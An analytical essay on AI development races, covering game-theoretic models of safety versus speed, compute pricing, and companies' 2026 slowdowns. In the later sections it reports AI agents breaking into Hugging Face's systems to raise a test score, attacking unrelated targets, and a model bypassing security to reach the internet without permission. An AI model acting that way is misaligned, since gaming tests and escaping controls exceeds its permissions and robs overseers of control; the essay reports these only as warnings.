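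Later research disagrees with *Racing to the Precipice* about the effect of information. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, cite a 2022 model in which revealing everyone's capabilities reduces the risk, unless the race is highly rivalrous and a team can almost guarantee a win by cutting corners. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams choose their safety level once and can't make agreements, although Armstrong and colleagues recommend agreements, joint projects and shared discoveries to reduce the danger.

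### Who should get cheaper computing power

Governments and cloud companies can influence a race through the price of computing power. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, if a developer spends X on safety and Y on performance, its performance p and its odds of avoiding a disaster s are

p = B × Y^β and s = A × X^α / p^θ.

The exponent θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. If developers are identical, raising the price of computing power makes a disaster less likely exactly when θ is greater than α/β.

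Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1. If θ is 2 and every developer doubles its spending on both safety and performance, the odds of avoiding a disaster fall by 29%. A higher price therefore helps, because it discourages spending. If θ is 0.5, the same doubling raises the odds by 19%, so a higher price lowers them.

The same threshold determines whether safety meets Christiano's criterion of taking a shrinking share of resources. To keep the odds constant as spending on performance (Y) grows, spending on safety has to grow in proportion to Y^(θβ/α). Safety takes a growing share if this exponent is above 1, that is, if θ is greater than α/β. So in this model, making chips more expensive for everyone reduces the risk only if researchers fail to find a safety method that meets Christiano's criterion.

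A government could also give cheap computing power to one developer. A large enough subsidy makes a disaster as unlikely as the government wants, because rivals can no longer compete and the developer can concentrate on safety. But a small subsidy can make a disaster more likely. This result assumes that the developer wants only to win and gains nothing from making its AI more powerful than it needs to be.

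In the model, subsidising the more careful developer reduces the risk of disaster only in some cases. It helps if only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety is far easier than it is. If the subsidised developer is only somewhat more careful than its rival, the subsidy often increases the risk, because the rival cuts safety to keep up. When the two differ in how much they fear a disaster, it can even be better to subsidise the less careful one. The subsidy lets that developer compete less hard, and the more careful one won't sacrifice as much safety to catch up.

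Jensen and colleagues couldn't solve their equations exactly, so they tested these claims at many combinations of values instead of proving them. The results still give reason to doubt that a slightly more careful leader always makes a race safer.

### Launching an AI at an expected loss

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two countries that are both close to launching a dangerous AI. Launching costs I. With probability π the AI is safe and gives the country that launched it a prize V. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each country D. If the winner takes everything, the two choices are worth:

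- launching: π × V − (1 − π) × D − I
- waiting while the rival launches: −(1 − π) × D

The expected harm from catastrophe, (1 − π) × D, appears in both lines, so it doesn't affect the choice. A country launches whenever π × V exceeds I, no matter how bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose π is 80%, V is 25, D is 100 and I is 10. Launching is worth 20 − 20 − 10 = −10, and waiting is worth −20, so the country launches even though it expects a loss. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region", which here runs from 12.5 to 37.5. If the catastrophe were ten times as damaging, the region would run from 12.5 to 262.5, so a worse catastrophe means self-destructive launches can happen in more situations.

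A country that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has a further reason to hurry. If it thought the rival's AI had only a 70% chance of being safe, waiting would be worth −30, and it would launch its own AI for any prize above zero. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". It grows with the harm a catastrophe would do, so the people who most fear a disaster can have the strongest reason to race.

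All of this assumes that the rival will launch if the country waits. If both wait, neither wins a prize or suffers a catastrophe, and each gets 0. Launching is worth less than 0 everywhere in the suicide region, so a country that is sure its rival will wait prefers to wait too. The game in this region is therefore a stag hunt, like Carlsmith's two-country race.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon found in 2025 that cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI outweighs the advantage of going first. Tan acknowledges this but replies that the countries in their analysis choose before the race begins, while those in his are already racing and expect each other to continue. He thinks inspections during a race would calm it as long as they showed that the rival was far from launching, but could set off a sprint once they showed that the rival was close.

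Tan also suggests two ways to change the payoffs. A developer could post a deposit and lose it if it launched without independent safety certification, or the winner could promise the loser part of the prize. In the example, a country weighing the harm to both sides would launch only for a prize of at least 62.5. A deposit of 200, twice the loss from the catastrophe, would raise the racing threshold to that level, and so would promising the loser 40% of the prize. Tan admits that nobody could post a deposit twice as large as the loss from a global catastrophe, though a smaller one would still help. Sharing the prize needs no deposit, but the loser has to trust the winner to keep its promise.

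### How long leads last

By Amodei's estimates of the gaps between developers, a six-week delay uses up half of a three-month lead over another American company and an eighth to a quarter of a six-to-12-month lead over Chinese developers.

In a paper on American and Chinese AI in 2028, Anthropic says that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, but that Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" in the intelligence of their models. Rivals can wipe out a lead by stealing a model's weights, but they can also catch up without them. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that Chinese laboratories use distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) to stay close behind American companies despite having fewer chips. A company therefore gives away some of its lead whenever it lets the public use its best model, and it gives rivals the whole model if it publishes the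 weights.

Companies that catch up may not copy the safety work. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, testified to the House of Representatives that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek showed the same dangerous abilities as Anthropic's models but lacked the protections. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and wants tighter limits on chip exports, so its account is not neutral.

Better security can make up for part of a delay by protecting the lead. According to *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a Chinese-language article from the Ukrainian news site UA.News, Anthropic now trains its most sensitive models on isolated computers and has fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Suppose six weeks of this work cut the chance of theft from 30% to 5%, and a theft would wipe out a six-month lead. On average, the work would save six and a half weeks of lead, slightly more than the six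 weeks it took.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some companies' safety rules explicitly take competitors' behavior into account. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped an earlier promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's report that month, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

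OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a similar clause, which lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the danger has changed, to announce the decision publicly, and to keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. In August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the company planned to revise its safety rules.

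These policies make some sense for each company. According to a report summarised by Fudan University, a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. The report proposes that well-funded laboratories in several countries pause together, provided they can verify one another's compliance.

A promise to pause only when clearly ahead may never take effect in a close race. If three companies are within two months of one another, none has a significant lead, and all three can keep going without breaking their rules. A promise to pause if the others also pause works better here, because every company can be waiting for the same signal. OpenAI's clause could also lead to a gradual decline in safeguards, since it allows a second company to relax its own after one careless release, which makes it easier for a third to do the same.

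Companies sometimes do more than their rules require. In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that Anthropic had held back its first Claude model for about six months, at a real commercial cost. Anthropic also delayed in November 2026, despite a short lead.

### What companies gave up in 2026

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced the company to pause its training. He later said developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt.

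That month, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers say that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow progress across the whole industry (Fortune, 2026). They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but don't ask any company to slow down by itself. IFP, a think tank that assessed the letter, found evidence of rapid progress towards AI that does AI research without people. It was much less certain how this would affect the speed of development and what dangers would result, but it still supported some preparation by governments.

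Some of the year's delays were involuntary. Export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks, and Fortune reports that government officials' findings also forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. By August, Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) compared the leading companies to racing drivers under a yellow flag, who must slow down and may not overtake. But Siegler noted that the companies had not formally agreed to slow down.

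Amodei went further in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons why he changed his mind about the speed of development: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He fears that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet. He argues that slowing down would have achieved little in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can learn far more from current models, and he thinks "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

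Under his three-part plan, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first part without waiting for anyone else.

Later that month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them bypassed security measures and got onto the internet without permission. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said the pause hurt its competitive position. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, although it had already paid for most of the model's development.

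Amodei announced Anthropic's delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that he said no security incident had prompted it. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also go 14 days without using it for research on making later models more capable.

The waiting period recurs with each such model, so it could add up to more than the single six-week delay. Four models would mean eight weeks of waiting. The actual loss should be smaller, because researchers can keep working with older models in the meantime. Smaller research projects also continue during the six-week delay. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents all of these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

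OpenAI's leaders published their own essay the same day, proposing limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Society would raise these limits as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show reliable protections for one level before moving to the next. They suggested roughly measuring a model's intelligence by how accurately it predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist admitted that laboratories calculate this differently, which makes their results hard to compare. Companies would have to solve this problem before relying on such limits, because otherwise each could choose the calculation that kept its own model under the limit.

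### Opposition and weak agreements

ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, from September 2026, reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its models over safety and security. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, also disagreed with Amodei and Altman. UA.News notes that fewer new models would mean fewer orders for Nvidia. Freedom Bunker quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement", the process that Amodei wanted to slow.

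The Associated Press reported in September, in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, that President Donald Trump promised not to hold AI back. On the same day, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, so a company that ignores it can gain time on those that comply.

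The Trump administration also agreed with China in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks on superintelligence. The channel could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, and the talks might lead to further agreements, but neither commits anyone to slow down.

Competition law may prevent companies from slowing down together even if they want to, because it could treat an agreement between rivals to limit their progress as a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Amodei says that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support for this reason, so in November he asked for legislation. According to Diario TI, he argues that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that doesn't comply could endanger the public.

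Critics suspect that such rules would mainly protect the companies asking for them. The founder of an AI video company, quoted by Freedom Bunker, says that leading laboratories can afford large legal teams and would use regulation to keep others out. He also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that this is typical regulatory capture, because capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, while the public is watching AI closely.

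### Whether most developers can be made careful

The events of 2026 partly support Carlsmith's view that better information can make even reckless developers more careful. OpenAI stopped training after seeing what its agents could do, and Amodei, at a rival company, cited the same incident as one of his two reasons for slowing down. Tan predicts that limited disasters won't slow a race, because the winner would still take everything. The attack on Hugging Face did slow at least one company, though it was much smaller than the disasters Tan has in mind.

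Competition can also reward caution. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company's responsible practices attract good employees and other companies then copy those practices. When people join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates tell them this. Amodei has a strong reason to believe his own account, but anyone could check it by asking the other companies.

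Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's strategy encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety. He thinks this is a bad trade if the safety practices they copy are still inadequate. Amodei accepts that leading the field also speeds it up. He says Anthropic isn't trying to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI, but he insists that authoritarian states must not get there first. That insistence is close to the reasoning behind Tan's saviour premium.

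The sacrifices may have been smaller than they appear. UA.News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day it announced its delay, although a stockbroker also recommended them that day and Anthropic joined a major share index. Semafor editor Reed Albergotti argues that slowing down suits the laboratories because each more powerful model is much more expensive to build. But Hornstein's title, *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers*, suggests that some buyers were worried. If caution is cheap or even profitable, more developers will probably choose it, which helps Carlsmith's case. However, their behaviour would then be weak evidence of what they would do if caution became expensive.

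The delays were also short. Six weeks is much less than the extra year or two that Amodei thinks is needed. OpenAI's pauses in July and September both followed incidents in which its AI had done something it shouldn't have. Developers can learn from accidents only while people can recover from them, so Carlsmith's argument also needs developers to respond to warnings. Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence that they do, because no incident at the company had prompted it.

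Making most developers careful might not be enough to prevent loss of control. If five developers could each build a dangerous AI, and each had an independent 80% chance of being careful, all five would be careful only about a third of the time. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's carelessness matters. In the main version of Jensen and colleagues' model, any developer can cause a disaster, and the least careful one matters most. Rogue AI seems closer to the second model, unless the first careful developer can protect everyone from those that follow.

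The stakes of pausing will also change. A company that paused in 2026 risked losing customers and some of its lead, but could hope to win them back with its next model. In Tan's race, the country that waits loses everything. Developers could be careful for years and then stop when they believe the next model will decide the race. Anthropic says it will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, and an extension could begin to affect its business in the second half of 2027. Its decision will show how much business it is willing to risk for caution while Google keeps releasing models.
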